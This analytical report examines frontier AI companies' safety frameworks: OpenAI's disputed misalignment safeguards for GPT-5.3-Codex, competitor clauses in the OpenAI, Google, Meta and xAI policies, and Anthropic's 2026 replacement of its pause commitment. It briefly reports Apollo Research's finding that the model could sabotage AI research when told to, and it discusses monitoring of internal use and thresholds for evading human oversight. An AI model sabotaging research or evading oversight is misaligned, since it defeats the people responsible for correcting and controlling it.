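OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability on indirect tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

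The text supports the Midas Project more than OpenAI. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, but the requirement beside it has no such condition. Another passage is more helpful to OpenAI, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy in models that are High or Critical in any category. OpenAI can also show that a model is safe enough by showing that it lacks autonomy, but the suggested evidence is tests of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of this kind. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a report on safeguards for internal deployment.

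It is less clear whether the model was dangerously autonomous. Irregular's results suggest that it was not, but US government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely deceived anyone but was very good at sabotaging AI research when told to. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's reply was an argument of this kind.

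The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side, Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In July 2026, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly introduced the misalignment safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

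If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI did not follow part of its framework, and a forecaster should trust the rest less. The release would still not count as a false alarm for the halting condition, because this requirement applied to OpenAI's own use of the model and did not bar a public release.

### Whether the framework guarantees anything

Months before this dispute, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework commits OpenAI to very little. They graded its provisions by how strongly each directs the company's behaviour, from allowing an action to demanding it. They found that the framework requests some evaluations and safeguards but demands none, encourages OpenAI to deploy models of "medium" capability, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones, especially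 if competitors have done so.

Coggins and colleagues' best argument is about the chief executive, who appoints the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its advice or act without it, and is responsible for accepting any remaining risk. The framework's only check on the chief executive is the board. They doubted that the board's safety committee was independent because the chief executive helped to lead it, but their evidence was an announcement from May 2024, more than a year before they wrote.

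Under OpenAI's framework, High models still "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, and the text does not exempt the chief executive from this rule. The chief executive's power to make the final decision is the power to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. A chief executive who found them insufficient and released the model anyway would break the rule, but one who leniently judged them sufficient would not. Coggins and colleagues also argue that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file", but this objection would apply equally to a strict policy. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also given OpenAI a legal reason to follow the framework.

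The claim about medium capability is weaker still. OpenAI said it removed the terms "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its operations, and the beta version of its framework had already allowed it to deploy medium models. Requiring no extra safeguards below a certain level permits such releases but hardly encourages them.

A company's behaviour can still be predictable without a guarantee. OpenAI added extensive safeguards to ChatGPT agent two months before Coggins and colleagues published their analysis, and added more to GPT-5.3-Codex five months after it. The analysis covered only the framework's text, so neither release refutes it. The misalignment dispute supports their more general point, because OpenAI interpreted its own requirement and released the model based on that interpretation.

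### What the High threshold predicted

A forecaster who read the April 2025 framework would have expected OpenAI to release both models with added protection against misuse, and it did. The framework also gave good reason to expect tiered access, which OpenAI was preparing for biology and launched on release day for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not cancel or publicly delay either model because of its rating. The framework correctly predicted that releases would continue, but this shows little about what OpenAI would do if it found its safeguards insufficient.

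The framework was much less useful for predicting how good the safeguards had to be. Nothing in it indicated that OpenAI would fix every known universal attack before one launch and accept six before the next. It also gave no dates, and the useful warnings about timing came from OpenAI's statements in June and November 2025.

The beta's rule might have led to a different outcome for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI would have had to repeat its hacking tests on the model with its safeguards in place and get a score of medium or below. That could have been difficult, because the safeguards deliberately left many advanced abilities available to ordinary users. However, the beta also set a higher bar for a high score in cybersecurity, which the model might not have reached even without safeguards.

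## Clauses that let a company proceed when a competitor has

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex because it judged their safeguards sufficient by its own standard. Its April 2025 framework also lets it lower that standard if another developer has released a model without similar safeguards. This is a competitor clause, a provision that loosens a company's safety requirements or makes them conditional depending on what other developers do. Anthropic's policy also has provisions about competitors, and Google can consider competitors' models when it judges whether the risk of misuse is low enough for a release. Forecasting when a company with such a clause would stop releases therefore also requires forecasting what its competitors will do.

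### OpenAI's clause step by step

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework covers marginal risk, the risk a company's model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. OpenAI reasons that a rival's dangerous, poorly protected model could raise the risk to the whole world and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

The clause lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards only if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It might therefore apply to a poorly protected model that a rival keeps in-house, although OpenAI mentioned only releases when it announced the new framework.

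OpenAI must then "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. The framework does not define rigorous confirmation or give anyone outside the company a role in it. If the rival's model were public, OpenAI could run its own capability tests on it and hire people to attack its safeguards. If the rival had developed the model but not released it, OpenAI would depend on the rival's disclosures, a leak or information from a government.

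Once it has confirmed the facts, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires. This is a permission and not a plan, and it extends only to the capability area in question, so a rival's careless cybersecurity model would not loosen the requirements for biology. Three conditions apply:

- OpenAI must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
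- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim.

OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the first and third conditions. The acknowledgement is the only step outsiders can reliably observe, and the framework sets no notice period for it. OpenAI could acknowledge the change on the day of a launch, so a forecaster who waited for the acknowledgement might get no advance warning of the release.

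Under the clause, OpenAI can require less protection because of a rival's model, but the capability thresholds stay the same. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model cannot make OpenAI's model count as less dangerous.

The effect on Critical models is harder to work out. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause covers Critical systems, but this summary omits all of its conditions. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI had not done so in April 2025, so it would be hard to use the clause to lower that standard.

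### Baseline risk in ordinary decisions

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's capabilities, how they could cause harm, the strength of the safeguards and the "baseline risk from other deployments". It assesses this baseline risk by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them.

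None of the three conditions in section 4.3 applies to this review. The group could decide that safeguards are sufficient partly because a rival's model already offers attackers the same help. OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment, because formally it would not have made one. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions and might mention rivals there, but it can summarise or redact what it publishes.

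Section 4.3 is an exception to the rule, so it lowers the probability that OpenAI stops after finding its safeguards insufficient by its usual standard, while the baseline review lowers the probability that it reaches that finding in the first place. In the worked example at the start, the probability of that finding had the largest effect on the chance of a stop. The company's reasoning is also hardest to see when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

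### Google counts rivals when it judges misuse risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026 and replaced a September 2025 version, in which Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Despite the name, they are closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one. The weapons threshold, for example, covers models that give attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 introduced lower Tracked Capability Levels for some risks. Google also sets alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

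Google's halting condition bars the release of a model at a critical or tracked level to outside users until "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For a critical level, the reviewers must also have a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The framework gives no number for acceptable risk and calls for proportionate mitigations, "balancing safety with innovation".

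Google considers other companies' models as one factor when it judges misuse risks. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are already public and have few protections. Google can also accept less than the recommended level of security against theft if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models.

| Provision | What the rival has done | What can change | Public notice of the change | Must the company's own protection be stronger? |
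|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards required | Required | Yes |
| OpenAI, baseline risk | Deployed a model past a threshold | The judgement that safeguards are sufficient | None specified | No |
| Google, misuse | Made a similarly capable model public | The judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable | None specified | No, but stronger protection counts in favour of release |
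| Google, security | Applied a certain level of security to a similar model | The security accepted as adequate | None specified | No, matching it is enough |

Google's corresponding list for models that can automate AI research or evade human oversight covers how well the safeguards work and how the model tends to behave, but not rivals' models. The difference makes sense because a would-be attacker can switch to another company's chatbot, whereas a model that sabotages Google's own systems does damage that no rival's release has already done. OpenAI's clause, however, applies to all three of its capability areas, including AI self-improvement.

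### How Google's releases fared at its warning levels

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google has to assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response, which usually means adding safeguards. If the model still seems far from the critical level, Google can even respond by moving the alert threshold. Google does not have to stop anything at this point, so the text implied that releases would continue after models reached an alert threshold, as they did.

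Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics quoted by Fortune (2025) called a breach of its public commitments. The model later turned out to have reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. That August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends longer on hard problems, to subscribers of its most expensive plan. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that it met the same cyber threshold and might also have reached the one for weapons. Google added safeguards as a precaution and continued to study the risk while subscribers used the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archived record of Google's disclosure.

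Google began restricting some releases in the summer of 2026. In July it limited access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding software flaws. Its security leads told Quartz (2026) that this would give defenders a head start "while mitigating against broader misuse". Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes how governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other organisations get early access to such models.

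On 30 September Google introduced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to Fairwind partners only. *What is Gemini 4 Argon* (The Indian Express) quotes Google as saying that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release, and that it would use early testers' feedback to improve its guardrails. Google extended access to developers on 13 October, according to *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* (Playtech.ro, 2026). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes the safety report's main finding, which was that Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google also could not rule out that the model was approaching a tracked level for evading human oversight.

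Gemini 4 Carbon followed the same course. On 28 October Google gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to "roll it out gradually + responsibly" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*. Google limited the first release to allow testing before the wider one, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. It then opened Carbon to subscribers of its top plan and to paying developers, a step that Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) dates to 10 November.

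Both models reached general release 13 days after their restricted release. These were mild release stops, since selected outsiders could already use the models. It is less clear whether Google's framework required the delays. The framework treats the scale of a deployment as a factor in the risk, so a small release to trusted companies is an obvious choice while the safeguards are still changing. But Google explained the limited releases by citing testing, feedback and the dangers of cyber capability, and did not say that reviewers had found the risk of a general release unacceptable. A forecaster using only the framework would have expected both models to reach the public with added safeguards, but could not have predicted the 13-day delay.

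The restricted initial releases also show that rivals can make a company more cautious. Anthropic had already limited access to its Mythos models, and Engadget described Google's approach as following a pattern familiar from earlier frontier models. The Indian Express reported that Google was keen to avoid a dispute with the US government like the one over Mythos. The competitor clauses do not describe this effect because they deal only with rivals that are less cautious.

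### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

According to METR's comparison, all four of these companies have a condition for halting deployment. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve companies they reviewed measure risk relative to their competitors, though their summary does not say which ones. They warned that this could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

Meta's condition that a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe scenario can let the company proceed when a competitor has. If another company's public model already made the scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not do so uniquely. A rival's release would then affect Meta's capability threshold, and the question of safeguards might never come up. OpenAI keeps its threshold fixed by using tools from 2021 as its baseline for biology, and Google does so by comparing its models with a world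 without generative AI.

xAI offers a more concrete case, because it published strong results for a model that was already on sale. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, calls the model's expert-level biology capabilities its area of highest concern and puts them significantly above the human expert baselines. The company relied on safety training and on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, to reduce many kinds of undesirable behaviour. It judged that its models generally posed a low risk of enabling malicious use, and cited the strength of existing controls on weapons proliferation. Those controls are a sort of baseline too, though one that governments supply and not competitors. The company was still using a framework dated 2025 the following spring, when xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported tests on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

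Since xAI promised only that it "may" shut a system down, even alarming test results imply little about a stop.

### Three developers

A simple example shows how these clauses affect a forecast. Suppose three developers each have a finished model above their threshold, with safeguards below their usual standard. Each would hold its model back as long as the other two did, but each has an independent 10% chance of releasing anyway, because it judges its safeguards leniently, rewrites its rule or breaks it.

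Without competitor clauses, the forecast for each company is a 10% chance of release, whatever the others do. The chance that all three hold back is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, and the chance that all three release is 0.1%.

If each company has a clause that it uses automatically as soon as any rival releases, the probability that all three hold is still 72.9%, because no release has triggered a clause. In the remaining 27.1% of cases, at least one company releases and the others follow. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent such an automatic response, so the last column of the table assumes that each rival's release gives a company that is still holding a 50% chance of following. If one of two holding companies follows, the other then has a second 50% chance of following.

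| | No clauses | Automatic clauses | Clauses used half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company releases | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| A given company releases | 10% | 27.1% | 20.8% |
| All three release | 0.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

Even the weaker clauses double the chance that any particular company releases, and they make it more than a hundred times as likely that all three do. They also mean that a forecaster should raise the estimates for the other companies when one releases. If the other two are still undecided at that point, the chance that each will release rises from 20.8% to about 67%. Without any clauses, it would stay at 10%.

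The chance of release also rises with the number of competitors. With ten developers and automatic clauses, the chance that nobody goes first falls to about 35%. A company that sincerely wants to follow its own strict rule would then release about two times in three because of other companies' decisions.

The model probably overstates the effect of the clauses. Companies without them also feel pressure to match a rival, and they can rewrite a policy that stands in the way. The first column therefore makes rules without clauses look more effective than they are. With a written clause, outsiders at least know beforehand that one company's decision depends on another's.

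### What the "more protective" requirement prevents

So far the model treats a release as all or nothing, but OpenAI's clause concerns the strength of safeguards. Suppose that everyone could measure this strength as the share of serious misuse attempts that a company blocks, and that all three developers normally require 90%. The first developer releases at 60%. The second may then loosen its own requirement but must stay above 60%, so it releases at 65%. The third must exceed the level of whichever rival it cites, so it also ends up above 60%. This requirement keeps the level from falling below that of the first company to move, whereas companies free to undercut one another could lower it with each release.

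That floor can be very low. If the first developer publishes its model's weights, users may be able to remove the safeguards altogether, and almost any protection would be stronger. A release with better protection can also still add risk. An attacker with a 20% chance of getting past each company's safeguards has about a 49% chance of getting past at least one of three, if the three are independent. OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk is therefore needed, and in these cases it is the main limit on a release.

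A requirement to be more protective than competitors keeps protection from falling only if companies can measure one another's safeguards. Suppose the first developer's protection is 60%, but the second, judging from outside, estimates it at 45%. The second then releases at 50% and sincerely reports that it is more protective. The third underestimates the second by the same 15 points, at 35%, and releases at 40%. Both tried to follow the rule, but protection fell by ten points each time.

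A company that underestimates its rival's safeguards may loosen its own, while one that overestimates them has no reason to. The mistakes that lead to releases will therefore mostly be underestimates, even if companies' errors are unbiased. Commercial interest would make underestimates more likely still.

Real comparisons are at least this difficult. Stelling and colleagues found that no company they reviewed had set a usable numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no safety report. It published 217 pages on Argon, but thezvi complained that Google kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets, and that he often could not tell what the test scores meant. OpenAI has promised to share information to support a claim that it is more protective than a rival. It can share information about its own safeguards, but the comparison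 also requires information about the rival's, which the rival has not promised to give OpenAI.

### The case against and the case for

Critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. Goldman and Kahn quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them that companies like it were signalling that nothing they say about safety is "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure really governs their decisions. Other experts praised the updated framework for its clearer risk categories.

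In the remarks quoted, neither Tegmark nor Marcus addressed the requirement to stay more protective, which OpenAI added to avoid a race to the bottom. Their worry still applies, because the requirement depends on comparisons that OpenAI makes itself. Marcus's broader point applies to any voluntary policy, with or without such a clause, and the industry's later record gives it some support. A Future of Life Institute report, summarised in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. That finding is not evidence that companies loosened their safeguards under a competitor clause.

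The argument for these clauses is that a company may not reduce risk by holding back alone. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a refusal by OpenAI or Google only changes which product the attacker uses. Google makes a similar argument in its framework, writing that some mitigations would protect society only if all the relevant organisations provided similar protection. It recommends very strong security for models that could fully automate its AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt this level of security. Strict security is expensive, and a thief who cannot steal one company's model weights can try to steal another's.

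This argument is good when the rival's model is a substitute. It is weaker if the rival's model is somewhat less capable or available only to approved customers, or if its developer withdraws it after a few weeks. The argument is also weak for harm that a company's own model could do without any attacker, and Google does not use it in that case. A company that holds back may also influence other companies, as the spread of restricted releases in 2026 suggests, and so affect risk beyond its own users. OpenAI's conditions would deal with most of these objections if OpenAI applied them strictly.

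### Has any company used such a clause?

No company is publicly known to have invoked a competitor clause to release a model. OpenAI justified releasing ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex by the strength of its own safeguards.

OpenAI arguably had a chance to invoke its clause in August 2025, when xAI disclosed the biology results for Grok 4. xAI had not tested its model against OpenAI's definition of High, and OpenAI would have had to confirm for itself both the capability and the lack of comparable safeguards. That same month, though, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, and it kept the classification for later models. This is slight evidence that OpenAI does not invoke the clause whenever a competitor gives it an argument for doing so. But it already had its biology safeguards in place, so it had little to gain from loosening them.

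OpenAI's framework commits it to saying so if it formally lowers its requirements in response to a competitor, so its silence is some evidence that it has not. Rivals may still have influenced its decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group can count baseline risk without an announcement. Google's silence is much weaker evidence. Google treats rivals' models as an ordinary factor in its assessments of misuse risk, so it has no separate decision to announce and could rely on that factor repeatedly without anyone outside the company knowing.

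## Anthropic replaces its pause commitment, February 2026

OpenAI's framework requires the company to hold back a dangerous model unless its competitor clause applies. Anthropic reversed this default on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its general commitment to pause with a promise to delay a model only in certain situations. Most of these depend on what its competitors have built and how well they protect it. Williams and Freund called this change the policy's most significant update.

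### What took the place of the pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such general condition. The central table in Version 3.0 lists four kinds of dangerous capability: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. It has no separate row for cyberattacks. For each capability, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do.

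Anthropic's own plans differ most from its industry recommendations for the more advanced capabilities. For models that help create new weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would gain little from using or stealing the model. This would probably require security at about level four of the five on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, study the most worrying routes to such weapons and share its findings with policymakers. It wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

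Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known weapons, the concern that had led it to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Releasing a comparable model without those protections would break a stated plan. But Anthropic no longer promised to hold a model back if the protections proved inadequate.

Two kinds of publication are meant to keep up the pressure that the pause commitment used to supply. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals that Anthropic calls public goals and not hard commitments. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken one just because it cannot reach it. One goal was to have an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants, outsiders who are paid for reporting weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company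 had only moderate confidence in reaching this goal by January 2027, and completed it in October 2026. The goal covered only the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, and no release depended on it.

The other publication is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must issue every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose where it falls short of its own recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now has to report and justify a serious shortfall, which was a reason to stop under the old policy.

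### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The promises that can still delay a release are in an appendix on competitors. Two of the appendix's three scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | What it must know about rivals |
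|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | How capable their unreleased models are, and what they will build soon |
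| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay its highly capable models as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Which of them have or will soon have such models, and how good each one's safeguards are |
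| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | How well one safeguard works, and what it costs the rival |

When Anthropic is in the lead, the delay lasts until its safeguards are ready or its lead ends, whichever comes first. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model whose safeguards need another six months, and its nearest rival is four months behind. Under this commitment, Anthropic would wait at most about four months. Once the rival caught up, Anthropic could release the model with its safeguards still two months short, unless the rival had strong safeguards. In that case, the commitment to match careful competitors would extend the delay.

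The commitment to match careful competitors has no such time limit, but it is hard to trigger because Anthropic needs strong evidence that every rival with highly capable models has strong safeguards. A single careless rival would prevent it from applying. In an invented example with three such rivals, each is 80% likely to have strong safeguards and, if so, 70% likely to give Anthropic convincing evidence of them. If the rivals are independent, the chance that Anthropic has the evidence it needs about all three is (0.8 × 0.7)³, or about 18%.

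Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which scenario applied and would have to use its best judgement. Under the 2024 rules, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it was unsure, which is why Claude Opus 4 got stronger safeguards. But under the appendix, uncertainty about rivals tends to release Anthropic from its commitments, because each scenario requires clear or strong evidence.

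None of the scenarios requires a delay when Anthropic is in a close race with at least one rival that has weak safeguards, or whose safeguards Anthropic cannot assess. Anthropic might still have to try to copy a single good safeguard from someone else. This gap matters because the industry is usually in a close race. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

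The appendix also has little to do with weapons. If a model gave dangerous help with biology but did not qualify as "highly capable", neither commitment to delay would apply, regardless of how far ahead Anthropic's competitors were or how well they behaved.

### Approval by the board and the Trust

In a close race, Anthropic might defend a release on grounds of marginal risk, and the new policy sets conditions for doing so. If Anthropic judges the risk from AI systems like its own to be high across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and advocate for regulation.

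Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. When marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

On paper, this approval requirement is a stronger check than OpenAI or Google applies to the same kind of reasoning. OpenAI's safety group can weigh baseline risk without announcing it, and Google treats rivals' models as one factor among several. But Anthropic doesn't define "a major role", and its Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. The approval also applies to the report, not to each release. Anthropic can release a much more capable model between reports if it publishes a discussion of how the model changes the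 analysis, so the board and the Trust might not vote on the argument until after the model is on sale.

In 2023, a commenter on Anthropic's LessWrong announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had already predicted that the Trust would not be a meaningful check in practice. Anthropic has since given the Trust somewhat more power. From April 2026, the Trust could request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needed its approval for the reviewers it chose.

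### Earlier exceptions for rivals

From the beginning, Anthropic's policy made an exception for other developers' conduct. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help in the defence. The exception did not cover ordinary commercial competition. Anthropic would have used it only in consultation with governments and would have made its case publicly as far as possible.

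The October 2024 version went much further. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause of six months later was similar but also required OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival.

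So a forecaster who had read the footnote already knew that a careless competitor might end the pause commitment. On this point, the rewrite changed less than a reader of the policy's opening lines would have thought. It changed more for cases with no careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic's model passed a weapons threshold, its safeguards were inadequate and no rival had acted recklessly. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop or to find interim protections that were just as good. Version 3.0 requires a delay only if the model is also highly capable and one of the appendix's scenarios applies.

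The change also shifted the burden of proof. Previously, Anthropic would have had to point to a rival's behaviour to justify setting its rule aside, but now it needs evidence about rivals before a commitment to delay applies.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. In February 2026, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

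The argument supports an exception for careless rivals, but Anthropic already had one. It does not explain why a company should stop making unconditional promises about weapons safeguards that it is able to implement. Anthropic had two other, more persuasive reasons for stopping.

One reason Anthropic gave for the change was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic could still act on its own doubts, as it did with Claude Opus 4, but doubts were a poor basis for persuading governments and competitors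 to act as well.

The other reason was that one company might not be able to reach the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cited RAND's view that the top level of its security scale, meant to stop the most capable state hackers in their highest-priority operations, is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, that could have led to an indefinite pause. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also thought the political climate had turned against regulation, so it could not count on governments for the help it needed.

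On the day of the announcement, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

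### Objections

Karnofsky was right about the text, but some readers had heard Anthropic employees describe a firmer commitment. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that in almost every conversation he had had on the subject, employees called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found consistent. Another commenter disputed that Karnofsky had been consistent, because Karnofsky had written a report in favour of if-then commitments.

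These are recollections, and the employees may have been sincerely describing what they expected. Still, the recollections show how a well-informed outsider could have become too confident that the pause commitment would last. Someone who relied on the footnote would have thought this much less likely than someone who relied on the staff.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI's reading of its framework, raised the loss of the commitment again in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces his complaint that Anthropic had abandoned unilateral promises to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that a separate compliance framework, which Anthropic had written alongside the policy, contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions that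 Anthropic had made for safety, such as filtering biology questions strictly and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agreed that these had been expensive but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Amodei's examples are evidence against the charge that Anthropic no longer cares about safety. They are weaker evidence against Calvin's specific point, since a company can make a cautious decision once without committing to make it again. Williams and Freund also regretted losing the commitment, though they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

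*Same Song, New Ticker*, published in the newsletter Tech Trenches, dismissed another conditional pledge by Anthropic, to slow down if all its rivals did, as one that "never has to be kept", because some rival never will. The same objection applies to the appendix's commitment to match careful competitors, but not to the commitment for when Anthropic leads, which needs no cooperation from anyone.

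### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. On 2 April it issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which clarified that even where none of the appendix's scenarios applied, the company "would strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer. Anthropic described the changes as mostly clarifications. Stops can therefore happen outside the rules, but forecasters can't tell from this statement when they would, since a company can strongly consider a pause and decide against it.

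Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated research in the April version and again in a July version. This threshold matters more than the others because Anthropic uses it to decide which models are highly capable, and therefore when the commitments to delay can apply.

| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
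| 3.1, 2 April | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or progress is, or will be, twice as fast as without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation, and the trend could lead to further acceleration |
| 3.4, 8 July | The same test of replacement; or progress is, or will be, twice as fast both as it would be without such help and as the fastest extended pace Anthropic saw before it, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely |

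Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally multiply the effective scale of training by nine in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

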